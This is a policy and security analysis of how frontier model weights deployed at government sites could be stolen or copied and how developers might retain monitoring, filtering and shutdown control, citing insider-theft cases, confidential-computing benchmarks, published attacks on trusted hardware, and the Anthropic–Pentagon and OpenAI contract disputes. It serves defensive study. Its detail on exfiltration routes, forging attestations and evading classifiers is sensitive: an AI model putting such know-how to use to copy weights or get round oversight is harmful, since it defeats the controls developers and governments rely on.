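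A security clearance is a judgement about whether the state can trust someone. An administrator who copies the weights on a superior's orders has done nothing to call that trust into question, though the developer may regard the copying as theft.

### Copying on the institution's orders

An agency could have several reasons to copy weights without the developer's consent. It might want to keep using a model after a contract dispute, like the one between the Defense Department and Anthropic, or to have another contractor train the model to refuse fewer requests. It might also want to share the model with another agency. Officials could believe they had the right to do this, and some licences might grant it. No case of an agency copying a frontier model against the developer's wishes appears to be public, so the concern is based on agencies' capabilities and possible motives.

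A disloyal employee copying the model weights has to hide it from supervisors, guards and the people who read the logs, all of whom work for the host institution. When the institution itself orders the copy, those people help make it or don't interfere. Two administrators can approve the transfer together, and the log can record it accurately, without the developer ever finding out.

A copy of the weights made on the agency's orders would probably stay in a guarded government building, where criminals are less likely to get it than if an employee had stolen it, although every new site adds more administrators. Developers that found out might also refuse to supply the agency again. Contract terms and outside inspection can therefore influence the agency, but they do little to stop an employee who has already decided to break the law.

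### Four losses by cleared staff

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, part of the time as a system administrator. According to a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The House Intelligence Committee says he began mass downloading on 12 July 2012, a few weeks after a conflict with his managers. The Intercept's *Newly declassified House intel report on Snowden is rifled with obvious falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics dispute the committee's account. The loss became public in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the documents.

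Harold Martin admitted stealing government property from the late 1990s until August 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He worked for at least seven contractors and held clearances up to Top Secret, with access to compartmented intelligence. Investigators seized storage devices holding about 50 TB from his home and car. In the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), prosecutors said they still had to review where the data came from and how much of it was classified. They did not explain how investigators had come to suspect him. DW reported that the judge acknowledged there was no evidence Martin had meant to pass the material on.

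Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified information in an online chat group for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023. By then, copies had spread across the internet. The Air Force inspector general found that members of his unit had failed to act properly after at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. His supervisors did not know he was posting the material. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

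The CIA case most closely resembles a theft of model weights. In spring 2016 an employee took between 180 GB and 34 TB of data from the network where the agency developed its hacking tools. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft in 2022. The agency did not notice the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the tools. The CIA task force wrote that if the thief had given the tools to a hostile state instead, the agency might still not have known.

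The CIA had accredited that network, and it met all the agency's requirements at the time. Yet its users shared administrator passwords, and the agency neither monitored their activity nor effectively controlled removable media. The task force also found that the agency had not acted in a coordinated way on warning signs about a person or people with access. Managers, medical staff and security officers had sometimes failed to combine what they knew. Combining such information would be harder at a site where the administrators work for an integrator and the security officers work for the government.

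The four cases show that a large theft can go unnoticed for months or years despite clearances and accreditation. They are too few to show that cleared staff are generally untrustworthy, because millions of Americans have held clearances.

### How far documents resemble weights

A single document can be valuable, and Teixeira could copy out its text or photograph the pages. Model weights are too large to steal that way. Prosecutors in Martin's case counted about 10,000 pages to a gigabyte, so a 1 TB file would be equivalent to 10 million pages. The thief would also need most of the file, since ten random pages of weights are worthless. However, RAND warns that part of a model may be enough for some dangerous uses.

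In other respects weights are easier to steal. Snowden searched many network drives, whereas someone stealing weights needs to find only one set of files and does not have to judge what is in them. The Martin and CIA cases also show that insiders can remove terabytes of data from secure buildings, although prosecutors had not established that all of Martin's 50 TB came from such buildings.

Large size can still make data harder to steal. The CIA task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. One reason was that the folder's size, several terabytes, "made it harder to export". The folder was also better protected than the material WikiLeaks published, so the case does not show how much protection size alone would provide.

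### The risk from many administrators

Suppose that each of n administrators has the same probability p of stealing the weights in a given year, and that each one's decision is independent of the others'. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 40 administrators and p = 0.1%, the chance is 3.9% a year. Ten such sites have 400 administrators, which raises the chance to 33%. These probabilities are invented to show how the risk grows. The table gives results for other values.

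| Number of administrators | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 400 | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |

If all ten sites hold the same model, a theft from any of them exposes it. The developer therefore faces the 33% risk, while the official who accredits one site may consider only that site's 3.9%.

Nobody knows the true value of p. Known thefts leave out undiscovered ones, and the number of people who could have stolen something is often uncertain. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that, before the NSA's reforms, the agency did not know how many of its users had privileged access. Staff had counted them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which the agency no longer had. Past thefts are also an imperfect guide because they involved secrets and hacking tools. Weights may attract different buyers, and a thief would need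 someone with suitable hardware to use them.

The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful. Snowden, Martin and Nghia Hoang Pho all took material from the NSA. Pho, an NSA employee, removed "massive troves" of classified information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*. Three cases at one agency suggest that weak controls there may have made theft easier for everyone. A careless integrator could create the same problem at every site it serves. An engineer who works at three sites should also count as one person in the formula.

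For a given average p, shared causes of this kind make at least one theft less likely than the formula implies, but they make several thefts in the same period more likely. If p is underestimated because of a weakness that all ten sites share, the true risk could be much higher than the table shows.

### Fewer administrators

Cutting administrators from 40 to 10 at each of the ten sites would lower the illustrative risk from 33% to 9.5%. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that a developer must aggressively reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, perhaps to the "low tens". Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggested that a more restricted interface to the weights would ease the conflict.

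The NSA struggled to make such cuts after Snowden. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had "culled" its system administrators. The inspector general agreed that the NSA had removed privileged access from people who did not need it, but found that the number of privileged users kept growing. The agency had withdrawn access from some users, made them reapply and then treated the resulting count as a reduction. Before relying on a site's promise to keep the number low, a developer should therefore ask for a current list of everyone with access and the date it was last checked.

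### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, one administrator requests a sensitive action and another must authorise it. This could apply to reading the whole weight file outside the inference software, restoring it from a backup or changing who has access. An administrator trying to steal the weights would then need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

With 40 independent administrators at p = 0.1%, the chance that two or more are willing to steal in the same year is about 0.08%, roughly a fiftieth of the 3.9% chance that at least one is. Requiring a second administrator's approval probably reduces risk by less than this, because one administrator may recruit another and a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them. If approval becomes automatic, the risk returns to 3.9%.

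Physical access needs the same control. The NSA introduced two-person access to its data centres after the Snowden leaks, but the inspector general judged this only partly complete. Auditors found unlocked server racks and other equipment at three of the four sites they visited. Controlling who enters the room is much less useful if someone inside can open a rack unobserved.

### Limits on outgoing data and removable media

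A limit on outgoing data gives the site time to notice a theft:

days to copy = size of file ÷ daily limit

At 1 GB a day, a 1 TB file takes 1,000 days to transfer, or about two years and nine months. Ordinary text use could fit within this limit. If each answer takes up about 3 KB, then 3,000 people could each receive 100 answers a day and use only 900 MB. Images, large data files and long programs could exceed the limit. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were highly effective and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to fail and cause serious disruption.

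The limit has to apply to every connection from the machines that hold the weights, including the one used for backups. Whoever can change the limit should not also be able to read the weights.

Past cases suggest how long a site might take to discover a thief. Snowden took documents for nine or ten months, the CIA missed its loss for about a year, and Teixeira's leaks lasted somewhat longer. A thief who needed 1,000 days would have to go undetected for longer than any of these three, though not as long as Martin. But if RAND is right that defenders should assume the weights' effective size is a tenth of their real size, the thief would need only 100 days, and all four insiders went undetected for longer than that. The site could lower the limit to 100 MB a day, but its 3,000 users could then receive only about 11 answers each per day.

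Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The site can disable unused ports, search people as they leave and allow removable media only at a supervised transfer station. An air-gapped site still needs data transfer agents to bring in updates. The NSA tried to reduce their number after Snowden's leaks, but it had lost its original list of agents to file corruption. It made all of them reapply in early 2014, and the number of approved agents rose over the following year. A host site could let a few of these agents bring data in and require separate approval for anything going out.

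### Tamper-evident logs

Administrators can often edit the records of their own actions. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by linking each entry to the one before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here ‖ means joining the two pieces of data before hashing them. If an administrator changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later one. A reviewer who has a copy of the final hash from before the change can detect it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the site has to keep copies where that person cannot change them. At SL4, RAND recommends protecting the logs in hardware.

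The method cannot reveal an action that the system never recorded, and someone still has to compare the entries with approved requests.

### Who reviews the logs

On a classified network, the host's or customer's security team will probably review the logs. The reviewer should not be one of the administrators whose actions the logs record, and should know that the weights are valuable even though they contain no government secrets.

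The NSA's reforms are an argument for outside review. In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of its 40 security initiatives. The inspector general then examined seven that concerned privileged access and found that the NSA had implemented two effectively and two in part. It had not effectively implemented the other three, which included technology to monitor privileged users. The agency replied that it had needed to act urgently after the breach and that nobody could eliminate the risk from insiders. That reply was reasonable, but Congress would not have learned from the agency's own report how much remained unfinished.

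A contract could have an independent auditor or a cleared employee of the developer check the logs on site. They would tell the developer only whether the controls were working, not what users had asked the model. The site could also send the developer the log's latest hash each day. The 32-byte hash would reveal practically nothing about the entries, but an inspector could later use it to check whether anyone had changed them since it was sent.

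Copying on the agency's orders is harder to police. A security officer who finds the copy in the log can confirm that a superior approved it and may see nothing to report. An inspector general is more independent and could ask whether the licence allowed the copying, but reports to the government and Congress, and the findings may be classified. Unless the contract lets a cleared outsider read the logs and tell the developer about unauthorised copies, everyone who can see the evidence may be forbidden to share it.

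## Encryption and attestation on hardware the developer does not run

Encryption on disk and in transit does little to protect the weights from the host's administrators, because the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing aims to stop administrators from reading the decrypted weights by keeping them in a protected area. The developer can check that this area is genuine before releasing the key.

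### From an encrypted file to a running model

Protecting the weights requires support from both the server's main processor and its graphics processors (GPUs). Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a confidential virtual machine, encrypting its memory with keys that the host's software never holds. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation (Gu, Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*), and its newer Blackwell GPUs also have it.

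The first three steps below follow the start-up sequence described in the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The last three show how a developer would typically use that sequence to release a key.

1. The host switches the GPUs to protected mode and restarts them. Each GPU will load only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The host starts the confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPUs to it. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on each GPU agree on a secret session key, which they use to encrypt what passes between them.
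3. The hardware measures the software by calculating hashes of it, and signs the results with private keys unique to those chips. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The virtual machine sends the attestation to a key service, a program that holds the key to the weights and checks the statement.
5. If the checks succeed, the key service encrypts the weights key so that only this virtual machine can open it, and sends it over.
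6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted connection.

In step 4, the key service should release the key only if

signature valid, m = m_ref, n = n_sent and chip not revoked

Here m is the measurement and m_ref is the value the developer approved in advance. The service sent the random number n a moment earlier, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. A chain of certificates must link the signature to the chip's manufacturer.

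Servers have a small secondary computer for remote maintenance, which can give a technician full access to the machine. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, GPUs in protected mode block this computer's access to users' data and disable the test connection that engineers use for debugging. The session keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so every restart needs a new attestation.

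A successful attestation shows that approved software is running on genuine hardware, but not that the software is safe. If the developer's inference program had a flaw that let a user export the weights, an administrator could exploit it and the attestation would still be valid. The customer can use the same measurement to protect itself. Its security staff can examine the software, confirm that it has no hidden channel to the developer, and calculate m_ref themselves. But every later patch to the measured software changes m, so the customer cannot install even an urgent fix until the developer approves the new value.

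### The cost on Blackwell GPUs

Operators have often left confidential computing off because it slows the model down. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on a different way to protect weights, cites earlier measurements of a roughly 10% to 20% slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reports much lower figures for properly configured systems.

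The tests used one server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each test ran the same model from the same disks on the same GPUs, once with the protection on and once with it off. The table gives the main results.

| Workload | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), four GPUs | About 1.5% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs | About 3% of throughput |
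| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% of throughput |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters), one GPU | 2% to 3% of throughput |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, modified software | Usually about 1% of throughput; 6.5% at worst |
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% of throughput |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters, eight GPUs | 11% to 13% more time; 24% in one low-precision format |

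Most of the avoidable cost came from commands. Each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on, and a model may need many commands to produce one step of its answer:

added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

vLLM, a widely used inference program, issued about 185 commands per step, which predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without protection. The remedy is to record the whole sequence of commands once and then submit it as a single unit. In an artificial test this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

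Normally, the GPU starts its next step while the software copies each new token back to the main processor, but with the protection on, the GPU had to wait. Another change moved the copy to a separate worker thread, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

A smaller hardware overhead remains because Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange with one another. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the overhead of protection and kept 94% of the throughput. The overhead per token is also lower for long answers, since much of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model reads the prompt.

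These results make speed a weak reason to reject confidential computing for a model that fits on one server. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low overhead figure. NVIDIA also found minimal overhead when it tested a Qwen model, but it sells the GPUs. A government site could still see the 34% to 39% loss if it ran unmodified software, and the loss may last for some time at sites that are slow to approve updates.

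The largest models may not fit on one server. Each B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, so a server with eight has about 1.46 TB, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each but not at two. The protected mode also blocks the fast direct transfers that GPUs in different servers normally use. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of losing these transfers. NVIDIA says its next platform, Vera Rubin, will extend the protected area to a whole rack of GPUs.

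### Whether weights are readable in GPU memory

Asad and Grunseid write that the protection keeps the weights encrypted in GPU memory, but Jain and colleagues write that the memory holds them unencrypted and the hardware only controls who may read it. In that case, someone who probed the hardware directly or got around the firmware could recover the weights.

NVIDIA does not encrypt the high-bandwidth memory on the H100, the main Hopper GPU, so Jain and colleagues are right about that chip. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA considers it safe there from common physical attack tools. Asad and Grunseid tested speed and assumed the system was secure, so their description is not evidence about whether the memory is encrypted.

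NVIDIA's documentation is less clear about whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU and say that data is decrypted before processing, but one sentence in their paper mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories". NVIDIA's marketing page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, says that GPU memory is protected, which could mean access control alone. According to NVIDIA's release notes, one single-GPU Blackwell mode encrypts traffic to "external video memory". That probably means memory chips outside the processor's package, which would exclude the B200 because its memory is inside the package.

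The weights are therefore most likely unencrypted in a B200's memory, behind a barrier that blocks other software. If the barrier holds, an administrator with only software access could not read them, but a laboratory able to open the chip package might. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the protection is not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks", and a government that hosts a model may well have access to such a laboratory.

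### Scrambling the memory layout

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make a raw copy of GPU memory hard to use. Inference software normally stores weights in unbroken stretches, in the order of the model's layers, so a thief can work out where each table begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each table across memory in 2 MB pages, which it can reshuffle while the model runs. It also fills spare capacity on the connection between the processor and the GPU with dummy traffic, to slow down anyone copying the memory over it.

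Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. A 64 MB file fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

different orders. But their simulated thief looked for the right order by trying one after another. A more capable thief might match pages by statistical patterns in the numbers, as someone fits jigsaw pieces together by their edges, and the paper reports no test of that.

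CloakLM adds little overhead once the model is running. A shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and shuffling about once every 1,000 steps did not noticeably affect speed. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to model loading, or about 18 minutes for 1 TB at that rate. It also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. At that speed, a thief could still copy 1 TB in about three hours.

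The CloakLM paper describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It assumes that the host's operating system and firmware are trustworthy, since anyone who controls them can read the map of where each page went. At a customer's site, the administrators control both, so CloakLM alone would protect the weights against someone who tapped the hardware from outside, but not against the site's own staff.

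CloakLM could be more useful inside a confidential virtual machine, which would hide the map from administrators too. Jain and colleagues present the two methods as complementary but report no test of them together. They ran their tests on L40S GPUs, which use a different type of memory from the B200.

### Published attacks on protected areas

Researchers have broken several of these protected areas, and some of the attacks undermine attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reviews earlier work, including TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers with physical access to a server monitored the connection between its processor and its memory. They obtained a key that Intel's system relies on for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could forge an attestation for an unprotected machine, and the key service would send that machine the decryption key for the weights.

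The paper's own attack used only software, without physical access, to extract the built-in secret from which each of AMD's Milan server processors derives the keys that sign its attestations. Milan dates from 2021, and AMD has since released newer generations. Still, an administrator is better placed than most people to run such software on a host's machine.

According to the same paper, AMD has introduced protections against some of the memory attacks. Intel and AMD have generally responded to attacks like TEE.fail by saying that their products don't promise to prevent physical tampering with memory. That conflicts with one of NVIDIA's stated goals, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as preventing devices inserted into memory connections from leaking data. The main processor's memory depends on Intel's or AMD's protection, and the weights pass through that processor on their way to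 the GPU, so a failure there can expose them even if the GPU is secure.

A classified site makes physical attacks harder for outsiders, since visitors cannot easily bring in equipment and staff would notice an opened server, but these obstacles do not apply to the site's owner. Confidential computing would stop most disloyal engineers, because copying the weights would require laboratory work instead of a routine command. But an agency that had decided to copy the model would have the time, the hardware and probably the specialists to attempt it.

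### Where the keys sit on an air-gapped network

On a connected system, the key service can run on the developer's own servers, but an air-gapped site needs it somewhere else.

If the customer runs the key service, encryption still protects the weights on a stolen drive, but the customer can release the key to any software it chooses. The developer can instead put the service in a hardware security module, a sealed device that performs cryptographic operations and erases its keys if someone opens it. The developer would load the module at its own premises, lock in the approved measurements and deliver it with the weights. The machine could then restart without contacting the developer, but administrators could not obtain the key by requesting it from the module.

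A hardware security module protects only the key, and the weights still have to be decrypted on the GPU. Gekker and colleagues' priority list includes a tamper-proof weight module meant to protect the weights as well.

The parties also have to decide who holds the root key, the master key from which the module's other keys come. They could split it so that neither can use it alone. One simple method is

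K = A ⊕ B

where K is the root key, A is a random number of the same length and ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The developer keeps A and the customer keeps B. Each part on its own reveals nothing about K. The two sides would need to meet only to set up or replace a module, but if the developer refused to attend, the customer could not replace a broken one.

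Intel, AMD and NVIDIA keep the root keys they use to certify their chips. The site needs only the public certificates, plus up-to-date lists of revoked chips and approved firmware. NVIDIA's verification tool normally fetches such information from the company's servers, so someone would have to carry it into an air-gapped site.

If the site receives a new revocation list every 30 days and takes five days to scan and load it, the key service may accept a compromised chip for up to 35 days after the chip is revoked. An administrator could extend this period by loading an old list or turning back the machine's clock. To prevent that, the manufacturer can sign and number each list, and the module can reject any list numbered lower than the last one it accepted. The module also needs its own clock to reject out-of-date lists.

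Refusing an old revocation list is also risky, because a late courier delivery could shut down the model. A new list could shut it down too, if a manufacturer revoked a whole generation of processors after an attack like the one on Milan. A customer would probably insist on being able to override the check in an emergency, and the developer would want the module to record each override.

### Keys that expire unless renewed

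A developer can limit how long it depends on the customer's good faith by issuing keys that expire. The module would release the weights key only until a set date, and the developer would send a signed renewal before then. The software in the protected area would also have to stop a running model on that date, since the decrypted weights would otherwise remain in memory until the next restart.

Longer renewals shift risk from the customer to the developer. If the developer sends a renewal every 30 days and each lasts 90 days, the site can miss two in a row and keep working, but the customer could keep using the model for up to 90 days after the developer stopped renewing. If each renewal lasted only 35 days, a single delivery more than five days late would shut down the model.

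Military forces already replace the cryptographic keys in their radios on a schedule, but the government issues those keys. If a model depends on a key that expires, the private company that issues it could disable the system by not renewing the key, and an American defence official would now view that possibility in light of the dispute over remote shutdown. The risk would probably be unacceptable for a system that plans strikes. A laboratory that uses a model for long research projects might accept it if each renewal lasted several months, because an interruption would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

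As a compromise, the customer could hold an emergency key in a sealed device that permanently records its use. The customer could then keep the model running through a war or a contract dispute, and the developer could later inspect the device to see whether someone had opened it. The developer would give up its power to stop the model in exchange for evidence that the customer had gone beyond the agreement. This would work only if the contract let the developer inspect the device.

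Expiry does nothing about a copy that someone has already extracted in plain form, which needs no key.

### Weights that run on only one machine

Device binding prevents the encrypted weights from working on other machines. The developer encrypts the weights with a key K, then encrypts K separately for each approved machine:

Cᵢ = Enc(PKᵢ, K)

The developer encrypts the weights, then encrypts the decryption key with the public key of the machine that will run them. The matching private key never leaves that machine's chip, so if someone copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted key to another computer, that computer cannot recover the decryption key.

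Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose licences of this kind to prevent customers from transferring weights between devices. They believe this use of trusted hardware is new. Both are independent researchers, and Vinjam has patent applications pending on parts of the design. The paper mainly concerns running models on personal computers and office workstations to save energy. Its examples centre on a 70-billion-parameter model, and a frontier model may be much larger. OPAQUE's proposed Weight Custody Manifest is closer to what a host site needs.

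Binding would be especially useful against unauthorised sharing between agencies. An agency could copy the encrypted file to a second site but could not use it there without the developer's help or a successful attack on the hardware.

Binding the weights to individual processors also makes repairs harder. When a processor fails, its replacement has a different private key, so the developer has to produce a new Cᵢ and someone has to carry it to the site. The developer could approve spare machines in advance, but the customer could then run the model on those too. For a large cluster, the developer might instead bind the weights to the hardware security module and let it approve replacement chips from a fixed list.

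### Who uses these protections

Google advertises confidential computing for frontier models on customers' premises. It announced that it had worked with NVIDIA to bring Gemini to Blackwell systems on Google Distributed Cloud, which comes in connected and air-gapped versions. In *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, Hecht named classified government information among the data that customers could protect with confidential computing.

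Most of the publicity is about the customer's data. When NVIDIA later announced that Gemini was available in preview on these systems, it said users' prompts and the data they use to adapt the model would stay encrypted. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that model owners can guard their models against unauthorised access and tampering. So Google seems to be using the technology to protect its weights too, but these announcements do not cover who runs the key service at an air-gapped site or what happens if the customer refuses to renew its contract.

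Other companies are starting to host the product. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) reports that Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers Gemini from its own data centres, with an air-gapped option, to customers that include defence organisations. Google would have to trust Cirrascale's administrators as well as the customer's, unless the hardware prevented both groups from accessing the weights.

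OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos probably runs without this kind of protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the protected mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs needs an Intel or AMD processor with the matching security features, but Venado pairs its Hopper GPUs with Arm processors. OpenAI may have protected the weights in other ways, but the laboratory's administrators could probably read them from memory on that hardware.

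## What the developer can still see, change or stop

Encryption and attestation may keep the weights secret at a customer's site, but still leave the developer with less control over how the model is used than it has on its own servers. Monitoring use, filtering requests, changing the model and switching it off each require a different kind of access, so a developer may keep one of these powers and lose the rest.

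### Four powers over an installed model

To see how the model is used, the developer must read users' prompts and the model's answers, or at least records derived from them. It needs access to the site's logs, either over a network connection or through its own employees, if the customer lets them in.

Filtering means stopping particular requests or answers. Developers usually do this with classifiers, programs that score each request for signs of forbidden use. A classifier can block a request only if it sits between the user and the model. If it only receives a copy of the request, it can record a problem but not prevent it. Someone also has to keep updating the classifier, because users find wordings it misses.

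Changing the model normally takes two parties. The developer trains the next version, and whoever administers the machines decides whether to install it.

To switch the model off, the developer must control the servers, the user accounts or an encryption key that the model needs, such as one that expires unless the developer renews it.

A developer also shapes the model before delivery, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, which requires no later access. This influence became a central issue in the court case between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

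### Anthropic's account of Claude Gov

In March 2026 the department claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied it in a court filing on 20 March. He wrote that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff could not log into the department's systems or see what military users typed. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* reports that Anthropic could provide an update only if the government and its cloud provider, AWS, approved.

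Anthropic repeated the claim in April in a filing to the federal appeals court in Washington (Newsday, 2026). The company also said the department could test each model before using it, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

Most of the facts here are undisputed, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A monitor on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy was a contract term, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

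Anthropic could still train a new version. A finished Claude model does not change by itself and cannot be patched like ordinary software, so each new version completely replaces the old one. The cloud providers and the department tested every version before approving it, using prompts that imitated real work and comparing the model's answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests.

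This account is more reliable than most company statements because the government could inspect its own systems and had a strong reason to contradict it. The government offered no rebuttal and eventually dropped its claim about remote access. The account is harder to reconcile with the department's statement to the court in March that it was working with cloud companies to ensure that Anthropic's leaders could not make unilateral changes. That work may have been only a precaution, since Lin found nothing in the record to explain how such a change could happen.

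### OpenAI's agreement and its March changes

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the department broke with Anthropic. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says three uses remain off limits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

OpenAI says it can enforce these limits through its cloud-only deployment, its safety stack and its cleared staff. Running the classifiers itself would help it to "independently verify" that nobody broke the limits. OpenAI also keeps its models off edge devices (computers in the field, such as those inside drones) and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. But a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send it to a drone over a radio link, so the contract has to cover that case.

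The contract's wording is narrower than OpenAI's summary. It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department could change its policy, but OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. The published excerpt supports this best for weapons, since it cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" without giving a date.

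Critics immediately objected that the deal left room for surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework it, and OpenAI published new language on 2 March. The original mentioned only "private information", which could have excluded location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. The new language prohibits deliberate tracking of US persons, including through commercially bought data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

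### How both accounts could be true

Anthropic says it could do almost nothing to an installed model, while OpenAI says it can monitor and filter. The table compares their accounts.

| Power | Claude Gov, as Anthropic described it in court | OpenAI's models, as OpenAI describes the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | No access to prompts or risk scores | Cleared staff "in the loop"; OpenAI does not say what they can read |
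| Filtering requests | A monitor records scores but cannot block | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers |
| Changing the model | The government and the cloud provider must approve a new version | Full discretion over the safety stack; nothing specific about new weights |
| Switching it off | No means of doing so | OpenAI can terminate the contract; it describes no technical means |

The difference seems to come from what each company agreed to do. Use of a cloud does not explain it, because Claude Gov also ran with a cloud provider. Anthropic handed a model to the department or its main contractor and had no further part in the deployment. OpenAI agreed to keep running software around its model after delivery. It could do this inside a classified network if its cleared employees ran the classifiers there and read the alerts. Staff at OpenAI's headquarters might then see no more of the prompts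 than staff at Anthropic's did.

Anthropic described a system that had been in use for a year, while OpenAI's account, from the day after the deal, described its plans.

Outsiders cannot determine exactly how much control OpenAI has. The company has not said whether its classifiers block requests or only record them, whether the department can switch them off, or whether its cleared staff can tell uncleared colleagues about a violation. The government redacted the section on system oversight in the contract papers it released. No court has examined OpenAI's account as closely as Lin examined Anthropic's.

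Some of the limits would be hard to apply even with a working classifier. Suppose an analyst asks the model which people in a file visited two addresses on the same day. Answering could be ordinary foreign intelligence work or forbidden surveillance of Americans, depending on who the people are and why the analyst is asking. The March language forbids "deliberate" tracking, so a reviewer would also have to judge the user's intentions.

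Rare violations are hard to find among many legitimate requests. Say users send a million prompts a month, of which ten break the rules. A classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

share of flagged prompts that are real violations = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

These numbers are invented, but they show why someone has to read the flagged prompts and know their context, since the developer would learn very little from statistics alone.

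### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied models to classified US networks since June 2024, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Its usage policy for the Department of War was looser than its public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

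In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Michael, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

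Two episodes increased the department's distrust. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Then an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the department's software suppliers, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

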